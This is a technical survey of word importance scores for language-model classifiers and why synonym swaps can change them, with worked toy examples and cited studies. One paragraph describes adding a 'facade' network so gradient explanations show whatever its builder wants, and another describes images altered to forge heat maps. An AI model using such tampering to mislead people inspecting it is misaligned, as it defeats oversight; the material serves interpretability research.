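# Word importance scores for language models and their instability under synonym substitution

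## Word importance scores and the effect of swapping a synonym

A word importance score is a number that estimates how much one word of a text contributed to a language model's output. Software often shows these scores as a heat map, colouring each word of the text by its score. The scores can change sharply when a near-synonym replaces a word, even when the model's output hardly changes. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.98. With "exasperating" in place of "tedious", the label was still negative, with a confidence of 0.97. However, the scores' centre of mass, which is the average position of the words weighted by their scores, moved by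 0.82 of a position in an input of seven (four words, a full stop and a marker at each end).

Someone who had seen the first heat map would expect the second to look nearly the same, with "exasperating" coloured about as strongly as "tedious" was. The two phrases make much the same complaint, and the model gave them the same label with almost the same confidence, presumably for the same reasons. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says that people generally expect the important factors to be similar when two pieces of data are close. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), people also trust explanations more when they meet this expectation. The expectation can be wrong, however, because a model may process two similar inputs differently, and *ExSum* (2022) points out that the explanations should then differ too.

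### What goes into the model and what comes out

A language model's tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the token in every later computation. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, but "tedious" and "exasperating" are still represented by different lists of numbers.

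A tokenizer may split a synonym into more pieces than the word it replaces. Scoring methods give each piece its own score, so the tester has to combine them into one score per word before comparing words. Sinha and colleagues tried averaging the scores and keeping the one with the largest absolute value. They chose the latter because pieces of the same word sometimes had scores with opposite signs, which offset each other in the average.

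A classifier is a model that gives a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative. It computes an output score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. The output score can be a raw number, called a logit, or a probability computed from the logits. The "confidence" of 0.98 above is a probability. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, compute an output score for each token that could come next. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives an example in which a model predicts "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", and the importance scores estimate how much each of the seven preceding words influenced that prediction.

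### Scores, heat maps and who uses them

An importance score, also called an attribution or a saliency score, is specific to one word in one text and to one output of the model. Many methods give signed scores, where a positive score means that the word pushed the model towards its label and a negative score means that it pushed against it. Heat maps of these scores have no agreed colour scheme. Those of Sinha and colleagues use green for words that push towards the label and red for words that push against it, whereas *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) uses red for words that push towards the label and blue for words that push against it.

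*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) groups the scoring methods into three families. Gradient methods compute how much a small change in a word's embedding would change the output score. Perturbation methods remove, mask or replace words and record how the output changes. Attention methods use attention weights, which set how much each position contributes when a layer combines information across positions.

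For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation methods in their daily work, partly to explain models to customers and managers. For 21 of them, the set of top-scored features was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The sign of the scores mattered to 19 and the order of the top features to 18. Hardly anyone compared the raw numbers from different methods, because the scales differ. Their examples came from loan decisions, with features such as salary or a past bankruptcy, but a heat map over text can be read the same way, by which words stand out, in what order, and whether they count for or against the label. A synonym swap that changes the top few words or their order therefore changes what these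 users look at.

*PLEX* (2025) lists sentiment analysis, misogyny detection and summarising computer code as uses of word importance scores, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies word-level scores to classifiers for psychological and social traits of language. Interest has more recently moved towards generative models, which the older methods fit less well. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that most of these methods assume a closed task with a standard form of answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) derives token scores from the probabilities that a generative model computes as it generates text, and applies them to eight models, though on only seven prompts.

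### What stability means

Importance scores are stable if texts with similar meanings and similar model outputs receive similar scores. The film review's scores are unstable. The published figure shows them only as colours, so a case with printed numbers is easier to inspect. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) used a patient's description of heartburn, choking and stomach pain, which a small classifier matches to a diagnosis. They changed "lot" to "lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked" in another. The scores come from LIME, a perturbation method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

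| Word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| heartburn | 1.77 | 2.16 |
| eat | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| vomit / puked | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| choking | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The swapped word kept almost exactly the same score, but other words changed rank: "eat" fell from second place to fourth and "choking" rose from fourth to second. Part of this change may be sampling noise, since LIME deletes words at random and its scores vary somewhat between runs on the same text. Still, a doctor who relied on the ranking would come to a different conclusion about which symptom was the most important after heartburn.

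Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, turn the definition into something a tester can compute. Let $x$ be the original text and $\tilde{x}$ a version in which synonyms replace at most $k$ tokens. Let $s_y$ be the output score for the predicted label $y$. The new version counts as similar only if

$$|s_y(x) - s_y(\tilde{x})| \le \tau,$$

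where $\tau$ is a small tolerance that the tester chooses. Among the versions that qualify, Yin and colleagues search for the one whose order of word importance differs most from the original order. The rank correlation between the two orders, a number up to 1 that expresses how similarly they rank the words, is then the stability of the method on that text.

The condition on the output score can decide whether an example counts as evidence of instability. Many studies, including that of Sinha and colleagues, require only that the label stay the same. After two more swaps, their film example ends as "a occasionally exasperating flick" [sic]. The label is still "negative", but the confidence has dropped to 0.57, close to chance. This last version still counts as evidence of instability under the label-only rule, but not under the rule of Yin and colleagues with any tight tolerance. Excluding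 it seems right, because the model's output has changed a lot and one would expect the importance scores to change with it.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the same point about images in *Rethinking Robustness*. They added random noise to a picture, so slight that the noisy copies stayed close to the original by the usual numerical measures, and the classifier mislabelled about half of the copies. With slightly more noise, it mislabelled 85%. Their definition therefore counts two inputs as similar only if the logits for the predicted label are also close. Without this condition, a test counts some of the model's weakness as a fault of the scoring method.

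When swapping a synonym flips the predicted label, or nearly does, a working method should produce new importance scores, so the change in scores should not be counted as instability. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) gives this as the reason for holding the output fixed, since a changed prediction would confound the test.

A separate problem is that different methods can disagree about the same text, even when no synonym is swapped. In Ding and Koehn's example about U.S. companies, three gradient-based methods colour the same seven words differently for the same model and the same predicted word. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met this kind of disagreement. A stability test does not detect it, because the test compares a single method's results on two texts. Two methods could each be perfectly stable and still contradict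 each other on every text.

Importance scores can also change because someone has tampered with the model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes how to add a small second network, a "facade", to a trained classifier. The facade's outputs favour no label, so the predictions stay the same, but the facade's gradients are much larger than the original classifier's, so gradient scores show whatever the person who built it wanted. A stability test changes only the text, and the change need not be malicious, since an ordinary writer might well have picked "exasperating" in the first place.

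### From images to text

The idea comes from work on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) called an interpretation fragile if an image can be changed so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same label from the model, but receives a substantially different interpretation. They gave the example of a doctor whose software classifies a tissue image as malignant and highlights one region. The doctor might examine that region, take a biopsy there or look for the same feature in other patients. If the software highlighted a different region in a practically identical image, the doctor would have little reason to rely on either region, even if both images were correctly classified as malignant. They found such image pairs for several gradient-based methods and suspected that the problem extended beyond images.

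Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They reasoned that an explanation meant to hold around a given input should stay roughly constant near it, and that people often use an explanation to predict what the model will do on nearby cases, which works only if the explanation changes little between those cases. In their most striking example, a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a dog moved the probability of the label "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the heat map beyond recognition. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), a companion paper, called this property "stability".

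Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured it by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and looking for the largest ratio in a small neighbourhood of the input. This is straightforward for images because pixels are numbers, so a tester can change them slightly and calculate the distance between two images. Words can't be changed by small amounts, since nothing lies between "tedious" and "exasperating". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, describes two consequences: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and a search can't follow gradients through a discrete input in small steps. A tester could slightly change a word's embedding instead, but the result would almost never be the embedding of an actual word, so it would not correspond to text anyone could type.

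Readers also notice changes to text. One swap in "a sometimes tedious film" replaces a quarter of the words, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns that a single word can completely change the meaning of a sentence. Limiting the size of a change to an image nearly guarantees that a person will see the same picture, but with text somebody has to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

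Work on text picked up in 2021, with different answers to this difficulty. In April, Ding and Koehn chose substitutions to suit the prediction being tested. Where the model must choose between "he" and "she", they replaced "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy". "Nun" and "woman" are not really synonyms, but the swap should not affect the choice of pronoun. Yin and colleagues automated the search for synonyms the same month. Sinha and colleagues followed at a workshop that November, and Ivankay and colleagues reported similar findings in 2022, adding attention weights to the methods tested. Most of the detailed evidence on synonym swaps still comes from these years and from classifiers about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with roughly a hundred million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. More recently, *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes unstable explanations to the "broken"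 texts that LIME creates when it deletes words, and uses a large language model to fill the gaps so that the texts are fluent.

Automatic substitution has its own weakness, because the replacement words may not preserve the meaning. In an example from Ivankay and colleagues, a program used a list of words with similar embeddings to alter a news item that begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location", changing "rumsfeld" to "clinton" and "location" to "places". The classifier still filed the item under world news, with a confidence of 0.97 instead of 0.99, but there was almost no correlation (−0.07) between the old and new importance scores. This is a clear failure of stability under the test's rules, but Rumsfeld and Clinton are different people, so it is doubtful that the two versions had similar meanings.

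## How the scores are computed and why a near-synonym can change them

Even a replacement that does preserve the meaning can change the scores, and how it does so depends on the scoring method. A model small enough to work out by hand makes this easier to follow. Suppose that a text has two words, that each word's embedding is a single number, $u$ and $v$, and that the model's output score is the larger of the two:

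$$f(u,v)=\max(u,v).$$

Suppose a classifier receives the words "tedious" and "dull" and outputs the strength of the more negative one. "Tedious" has strength $u=1.00$ and "dull" has strength $v=0.98$, so the output is 1.00. Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating", for which $u=0.96$, lowers the output only to 0.98, the strength of "dull". The two words are redundant because either alone would produce nearly the same output.

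The example is artificial, but real networks can contain the same function. ReLU, a common building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that $\max(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+v$.

### Gradient scores

To compute a gradient score, the tester runs the model on the text, takes the output score $s_y$ for the predicted label and differentiates it with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of each word. The result is a vector $g_i=\partial s_y/\partial e_i$ with as many entries as the embedding. Yin and colleagues use two ways of turning this vector into one number:

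$$\text{gradient norm}_i=\lVert g_i\rVert_2,\qquad \text{gradient times input}_i=g_i\cdot e_i .$$

The norm is the length of the vector, so it is never negative. The product can be positive or negative, and in a linear model it equals the amount the word adds to the output.

In the toy model, the derivative is 1 for the larger number and 0 for the smaller. The gradient norms are therefore (1, 0) before the swap and (0, 1) after it, and gradient times input goes from (1.00, 0) to (0, 0.98). The swap moves all of the credit to "dull", the word it left unchanged.

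Replacing a word with a synonym changes these scores because the gradient is computed at a different input. Each word's gradient depends on the embeddings of all the words, so one swap can change every score in the text. With gradient times input, the swapped word's score also changes because its embedding is part of the product. Each score is a sum of several hundred positive and negative terms that largely cancel. If the positive terms add up to 3.00 and the negative ones to −2.90, the score is 0.10, and it becomes negative if the negative terms grow by 5% in magnitude. The gradient norm has no such cancellation, which may partly explain why Yin and colleagues found it more stable than gradient times input on BERT.

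### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a known defect of plain gradients with the one-input function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though nothing else could have raised the output. Replacing a word with a synonym can move the input into such a flat region. If $x$ goes from 0.98 to 1.02, the output goes from 0.98 to 1.00, but gradient times input falls from 0.98 to 0.

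Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $b$, which for text can be a row of all-zero embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the real input $e$. It adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_j (e_{ij}-b_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_y\big(b+t(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\,dt ,$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of word $i$'s embedding. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness. On the plateau example, completeness alone settles the matter, since there is only one input to receive the credit: its score goes from 0.98 to 1.00, in step with the output.

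With two words, completeness determines only the sum of their scores. In the toy model, the first number is larger than the second along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.98), so the derivative for "dull" is zero throughout and the scores are (1.00, 0). After the swap, the number for "dull" is larger along the whole line, and the scores are (0, 0.98). Averaging over the line doesn't help because the line never crosses from one side of the tie to the other. At an exact tie, the line runs along the crease of the function, where the derivatives don't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this case to show that integrated gradients can be undefined.

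Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies various sets of axioms, such as completeness and a zero score for an input that has no effect. None of these axioms requires similar inputs to receive similar scores, so a near-synonym can change the scores without violating them. One axiom requires equal credit for two interchangeable inputs, but only when their values are equal, so it doesn't apply when the values are 1.00 and 0.98.

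On real text, a synonym moves the end of the line and so changes every point on it except the baseline. The scores therefore also depend on how the model behaves far from the text, on half-strength embeddings that correspond to no words. The sum over $j$ brings back the cancellation problem. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, note that positive and negative parts cancel when the scores of a token's embedding dimensions are added up. Ivankay and colleagues give the example of a review praising a horror film's "friday-night excitement and milla power". When "arousal" replaced "excitement" and "wattage" replaced "power", the classifier's confidence in the positive label stayed at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients was below 0.2.

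### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no derivatives. The tester deletes one word at a time, or replaces it with a mask or a zero embedding, and records how far the output falls:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_i=s_y(x)-s_y(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. In the toy model, deleting "tedious" lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.98 and deleting "dull" changes nothing, so the scores are (0.02, 0). After the swap they are (0, 0.02). Both words look almost irrelevant in both versions, although the output would be 0 without them, because each covers for the other when only one is missing.

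Deleting the swapped word leaves the same text before and after the swap, so that word's occlusion score changes by exactly as much as the model's output does. If the stability test requires the output to change by at most $\tau$, the swapped word's score also changes by at most $\tau$. The other words' scores can change by more, because they also depend on the model's output for a shortened text that contains the synonym, and the test does not limit how much that output changes.

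### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both rely on deleting several words at once. Let $x_S$ be the text with only the words in the set $S$ left in. LIME draws many such sets at random, records $s_y(x_S)$ for each and fits a linear model by choosing the numbers $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-s_y(x_S)\Big)^2 .$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ usually counts texts close to the original more heavily, and the fitted $\beta_i$ is the score of word $i$.

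The toy model has only four possible texts: both words, "tedious" alone, "dull" alone and nothing. Its outputs for these are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0. With equal weight on all four, $\beta_i$ is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "tedious" that is $1.00-0.49=0.51$ and for "dull" $0.99-0.50=0.49$. After the swap, the scores are 0.48 and 0.50. However, the linear model fits poorly. Before the swap, it misses each of the four outputs by 0.245 and predicts 1.245 instead of 1.00 for the full text, because a sum can't represent that the second word adds almost nothing once the first is there.

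The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output rises when word $i$ arrives. For a text of $n$ words it equals

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(s_y(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-s_y(x_S)\big).$$

Two words can be added in two orders. "Tedious" adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, an average of 0.51, while "dull" adds 0.98 or 0, an average of 0.49. After the swap, "exasperating" adds 0.96 or 0 and "dull" adds 0.98 or 0.02, so the scores are 0.48 and 0.50. These Shapley values match the equally weighted LIME scores in this example. They also satisfy completeness, so their total again changes with the output. Calculating them exactly requires the output for every subset of the words, more than a million texts for a 20-word sentence, so software usually samples for Shapley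 values too.

The agreement between the two methods is partly a matter of having only two words. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that LIME with equal weights gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's contribution over all sets of the other words and counts each set equally. With three or more words this can differ from the Shapley value. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weighting that makes the linear fit produce Shapley values for any length of text:

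$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

This weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, so the fit must match both exactly. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a fit of this kind satisfies completeness only if those two weights are infinite. Ordinary LIME uses finite weights, so its scores don't have to add up to the change in output.

At the opposite extreme, where nearly all the weight goes to the texts closest to the original, Lin and colleagues show that LIME becomes equivalent to occlusion. In the toy model, a tester could get LIME scores of either (0.51, 0.49) or (0.02, 0) for the same text and the same model by changing only the weighting. Two sets of LIME scores are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

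A synonym affects LIME and Shapley values through all the shortened texts that contain it. Many of these texts are fragments unlike anything in the model's training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about Shapley values, and a synonym may change the model's output on a fragment differently from its output on the full sentence. But each score averages over many fragments, so one unusual change affects it less than it would affect an occlusion score.

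### What the toy model shows

| Method | "tedious", "dull" | "exasperating", "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient norm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0 | 0, 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00, 0 | 0, 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.02, 0 | 0, 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.50 |

The ranking flips in every row, but the size of the change in scores differs greatly between methods. Integrated gradients moved nearly the whole output from one word to the other, while no Shapley value changed by more than 0.03. A tester who compared only the order of the words would miss this difference and find all six methods equally unstable. Colour displays can also hide it. Occlusion scores changed by only 0.02, but software that rescales colours so that the top word is always the darkest would make that change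 look as large as the one for integrated gradients.

Credit is most likely to jump when words are redundant. This is common in film reviews because a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to give several reasons, any one of which may be enough for the label. There is often no good answer to which of two redundant words was important. Shapley values split the credit between them, integrated gradients gives it to the word that is slightly stronger evidence, and occlusion gives next to nothing to either. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the first two methods on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

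With the minimum, by contrast, both words are needed. Using the same embeddings as before, the synonym lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.96. The integrated gradients scores flip again, from (0, 0.98) to (0.96, 0). However, the Shapley values only go from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.48, 0.48) and the occlusion scores from (0.98, 0.98) to (0.96, 0.96), so the two words stay tied under both methods. The gradient methods therefore flip because of the crease in the function, whether or not the words are redundant, while the earlier flips in the deletion methods came from redundancy.

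### Why a stable output does not imply stable scores

A stability test holds the output nearly fixed, but the gradient can still change a lot, because a function's values at two points don't determine its slope at either one. For example, $0.01\sin(100x)$ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and it equals 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=\pi/100 \approx 0.031$, but its slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second.

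What limits the change in slope is curvature. A gradient is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

$$\lVert\nabla s_y(e)-\nabla s_y(\tilde e)\rVert\le L\,\lVert e-\tilde e\rVert .$$

The gradient can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two sets of embeddings, so $L$ limits how sharply the function can bend. The toy model has no finite $L$. The swap moved $u$ by 0.04 and changed the gradient by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which would require an $L$ of at least 35. A swap from 0.981 to 0.979 would change the gradient just as much and require an $L$ of over 700, and smaller steps across the crease would require still larger values. A smoothed maximum, with the crease rounded, would have a finite $L$.

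The same inequality gives limits for the other gradient-based scores. If $D$ is the distance between the two sets of embeddings, gradient times input for word $i$ changes by at most

$$L D\,\lVert e_i\rVert+\lVert\tilde g_i\rVert\,\lVert e_i-\tilde e_i\rVert ,$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the gradient after the swap. The second term is zero for every word except the swapped one. For integrated gradients, the two lines start at the same baseline and are only $tD$ apart at step $t$, so the averaged gradient changes by at most $LD/2$, half the limit for the plain gradient. The catch is that $L$ must then hold along the whole of both lines, and not just near the text.

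In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) studied the surface formed by all inputs to an image classifier that have the same output score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the gradient's direction changes a lot between two nearby points on it, the surface must bend sharply. They prove that the change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. This limit is loose when two inputs are close in a straight line but far apart along a strongly bent surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp folds, where the curvature is infinite.

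In their experiments, they altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly so that its heat map matched that of a cat picture, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. They repeated this on 100 random pairs of images for each of six scoring methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. Every time, the predicted class stayed the same and the altered image's heat map closely resembled the target. A synonym swap is much cruder than a search over all pixels, so we can't infer from these results how often an ordinary swap will change the scores this way. BERT also uses a smooth function in place of ReLU, so its curvature is finite, though it can still be large.

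The size of the gradient also matters, because a heat map depends on relative scores. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the relative change in the gradient between two inputs is roughly at most the distance between them times a normalised curvature, which is the curvature divided by the size of the gradient. Where the gradient is very small, even slight curvature can change the heat map completely.

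Deletion-based scores need a weaker condition. Lin and colleagues prove that if the model's output itself changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two inputs, the scores for $d$ input features change, as a whole, by at most

$$2\sqrt d\;K\,\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert$$

for occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf values, provided that a fixed baseline replaces whatever is deleted. The condition concerns the steepness of the model and not its curvature, so a crease does no harm. The toy model has $K=1$ and $d=2$, and the swap moved the input by 0.04, so the limit is 0.113. The Shapley values actually moved by 0.032 and the occlusion scores by 0.028, whereas gradient times input moved by 1.40.

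This is an advantage of deletion methods, but it's easy to overstate. Lin and colleagues describe their limits as conservative, and $K$ is hard to compute for a realistic network. The limit also doesn't prevent rankings from changing, and in the toy model they flipped for every method. The limit is looser if the tester fills the gaps with words that fit the rest of the sentence, as LIME-LLM does, instead of using a fixed baseline. The synonym then influences the fillers too, so Lin and colleagues add an extra term to the limit.

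### Synonyms that are far apart for the model

All of these limits grow with the distance between the old and new embeddings, and two words that seem synonymous to a person may not be close in the model's embedding space. Programs that search for synonyms often don't check this distance. Ivankay and colleagues took their candidates from a separate set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, while BERT and the other transformers they tested used their own embeddings.

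In the toy model with "tedious" at 1.00 and "dull" at 0.98, replacing "dull" with a distant synonym that the model scores as only weakly negative lowers $v$ to 0.30. The output stays at 1.00, and gradient times input and integrated gradients stay at (1.00, 0). But the occlusion score of "tedious" rises from 0.02 to 0.70, and the Shapley values change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.85, 0.15). This time the deletion methods are unstable. Arguably they are also right, because the input no longer contains another strongly negative word, so the model now depends on "tedious".

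A difference in tokenization can have similar effects. If the tokenizer keeps "tedious" whole but splits its replacement into three pieces, every later word moves two positions to the right. BERT adds a position embedding to each token's own embedding, so this shift changes the input vectors of all the later words. Occluding a single piece also leaves a broken word, which the model may treat in unexpected ways.

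### Attention weights

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer computes anyway, so using them as importance scores costs almost nothing. In each attention head, every position has a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $w$, which the head computes from the embeddings that reach it. The position's output is a weighted average of the value vectors of all positions:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_q})}{\sum_m\exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_q})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j\alpha_j w_j ,$$

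where $d_q$ is the length of the query vector. The weight $\alpha_j$ is the score of word $j$. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the tester has to choose a head or average over several. After the first layer, moreover, each position holds a mixture of information from several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, object that heat maps of attention usually treat these mixtures as if they were still the original words.

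A synonym has a different key, which changes its own weight and, because the weights must add up to 1, the weights of the other words. The exponential can magnify the difference. In the toy model, a single attention head can approximate the maximum, with $u$ and $v$ as the values and $100u$ and $100v$ in the exponentials. The swap then changes the weights from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.88) and the output from 0.998 to 0.978.

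Attention weights can also be unstable without a sharp exponential. If two positions have the same value vector $w$, together they contribute $\alpha_1w+\alpha_2w=(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)w$, so only the sum of their weights affects the head's output. Changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.6 would make the heat map show a different word as the most important, but it wouldn't change anything the model does afterwards. A synonym can cause this kind of shift if it changes the keys but leaves the two values nearly equal.

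Brunner and colleagues prove a general version. Each value vector in a BERT attention head has 64 entries. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others, and weight can shift among them without changing the output. For a text of 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to do this, even if the weights must stay positive and add up to 1. For a short text such as "a sometimes tedious film", the theorem doesn't guarantee any such shift, though two value vectors may still happen to be alike.

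One proposed correction is to subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, which leaves "effective attention". In BERT's middle layers, raw attention is concentrated on the separator token, a marker that the tokenizer adds between or after sentences. This peak disappears in effective attention, so it had no influence on the output. But effective attention can be negative, so it is harder to read as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a proper distribution.

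### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a prediction before anyone tested them with synonyms. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights do explain predictions, they should agree with other importance scores, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mostly tested BiLSTMs with one attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

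Attention and gradient scores agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when a simple network that processes each word separately replaced the BiLSTM. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer, which would apply to transformers too.

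Jain and Wallace then kept the text fixed and changed the attention weights directly. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but they found others concentrated on "was" that gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. In most of their datasets, they could find very different weights for many texts while keeping the output within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic. The label for these seems to depend on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

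In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that the correlations were weak but disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. They argued that a trained part of the model computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace had removed this part and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 weights, and the new weights had to preserve only one number, so Jain and Wallace could be expected to find alternatives. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

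They supported this with their own experiments. First, they forced the model to spread its attention evenly. On a news classification task, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention barely mattered there and the task was a poor test case. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter that even a different model can use.

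Finally, they trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. This answers their own objection, since the second model computes its weights in the normal way. The training produced different weights, although they couldn't differ as much as those that Jain and Wallace had set by hand. When they passed weights from such a second model to the simpler network, its score on IMDB was only 0.700, worse than with equal weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to get different weights on those tasks.

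The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to be than about the facts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace concede that gradient scores are not ground truth and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's concession matters more for synonym tests, because if models can make the same predictions with different attention, a change in the attention heat map after a swap is weak evidence that the model has started to rely on different words.

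Recent work on generative models has produced similar results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model was told not to use a certain word. Attention to the forbidden word within the instruction was almost the same when the model used the word anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in models of up to 3 billion parameters and tested whether this affected how well the models used earlier context. They found no effect in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, possible harm in the larger LLaMA model, and a mixed effect in a fourth model that was about zero overall. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens back, while the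 null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, and they ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds.

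## Comparing two sets of scores

To measure how far a synonym has moved the importance scores, a tester has to reduce two lists of scores to one number. The tester chooses which scores to pair across the lists and how to combine their differences, and these choices can affect the result more than the synonym does. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, applied nine measures to the LIME scores for the example of the patient with heartburn, before and after "vomit" became "puked". On a scale where 1 means identical, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

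### Lining up the lists

Both lists of importance scores must be computed for the same output score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a test that kept the text, the model and the predicted token fixed and changed only the output score, from the token's logit to its log-probability. The log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, so its gradient is different. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.57, and the top-5 overlap was 0.60. A tester who accidentally mixed the two output scores would see a large change in word importance without replacing any word.

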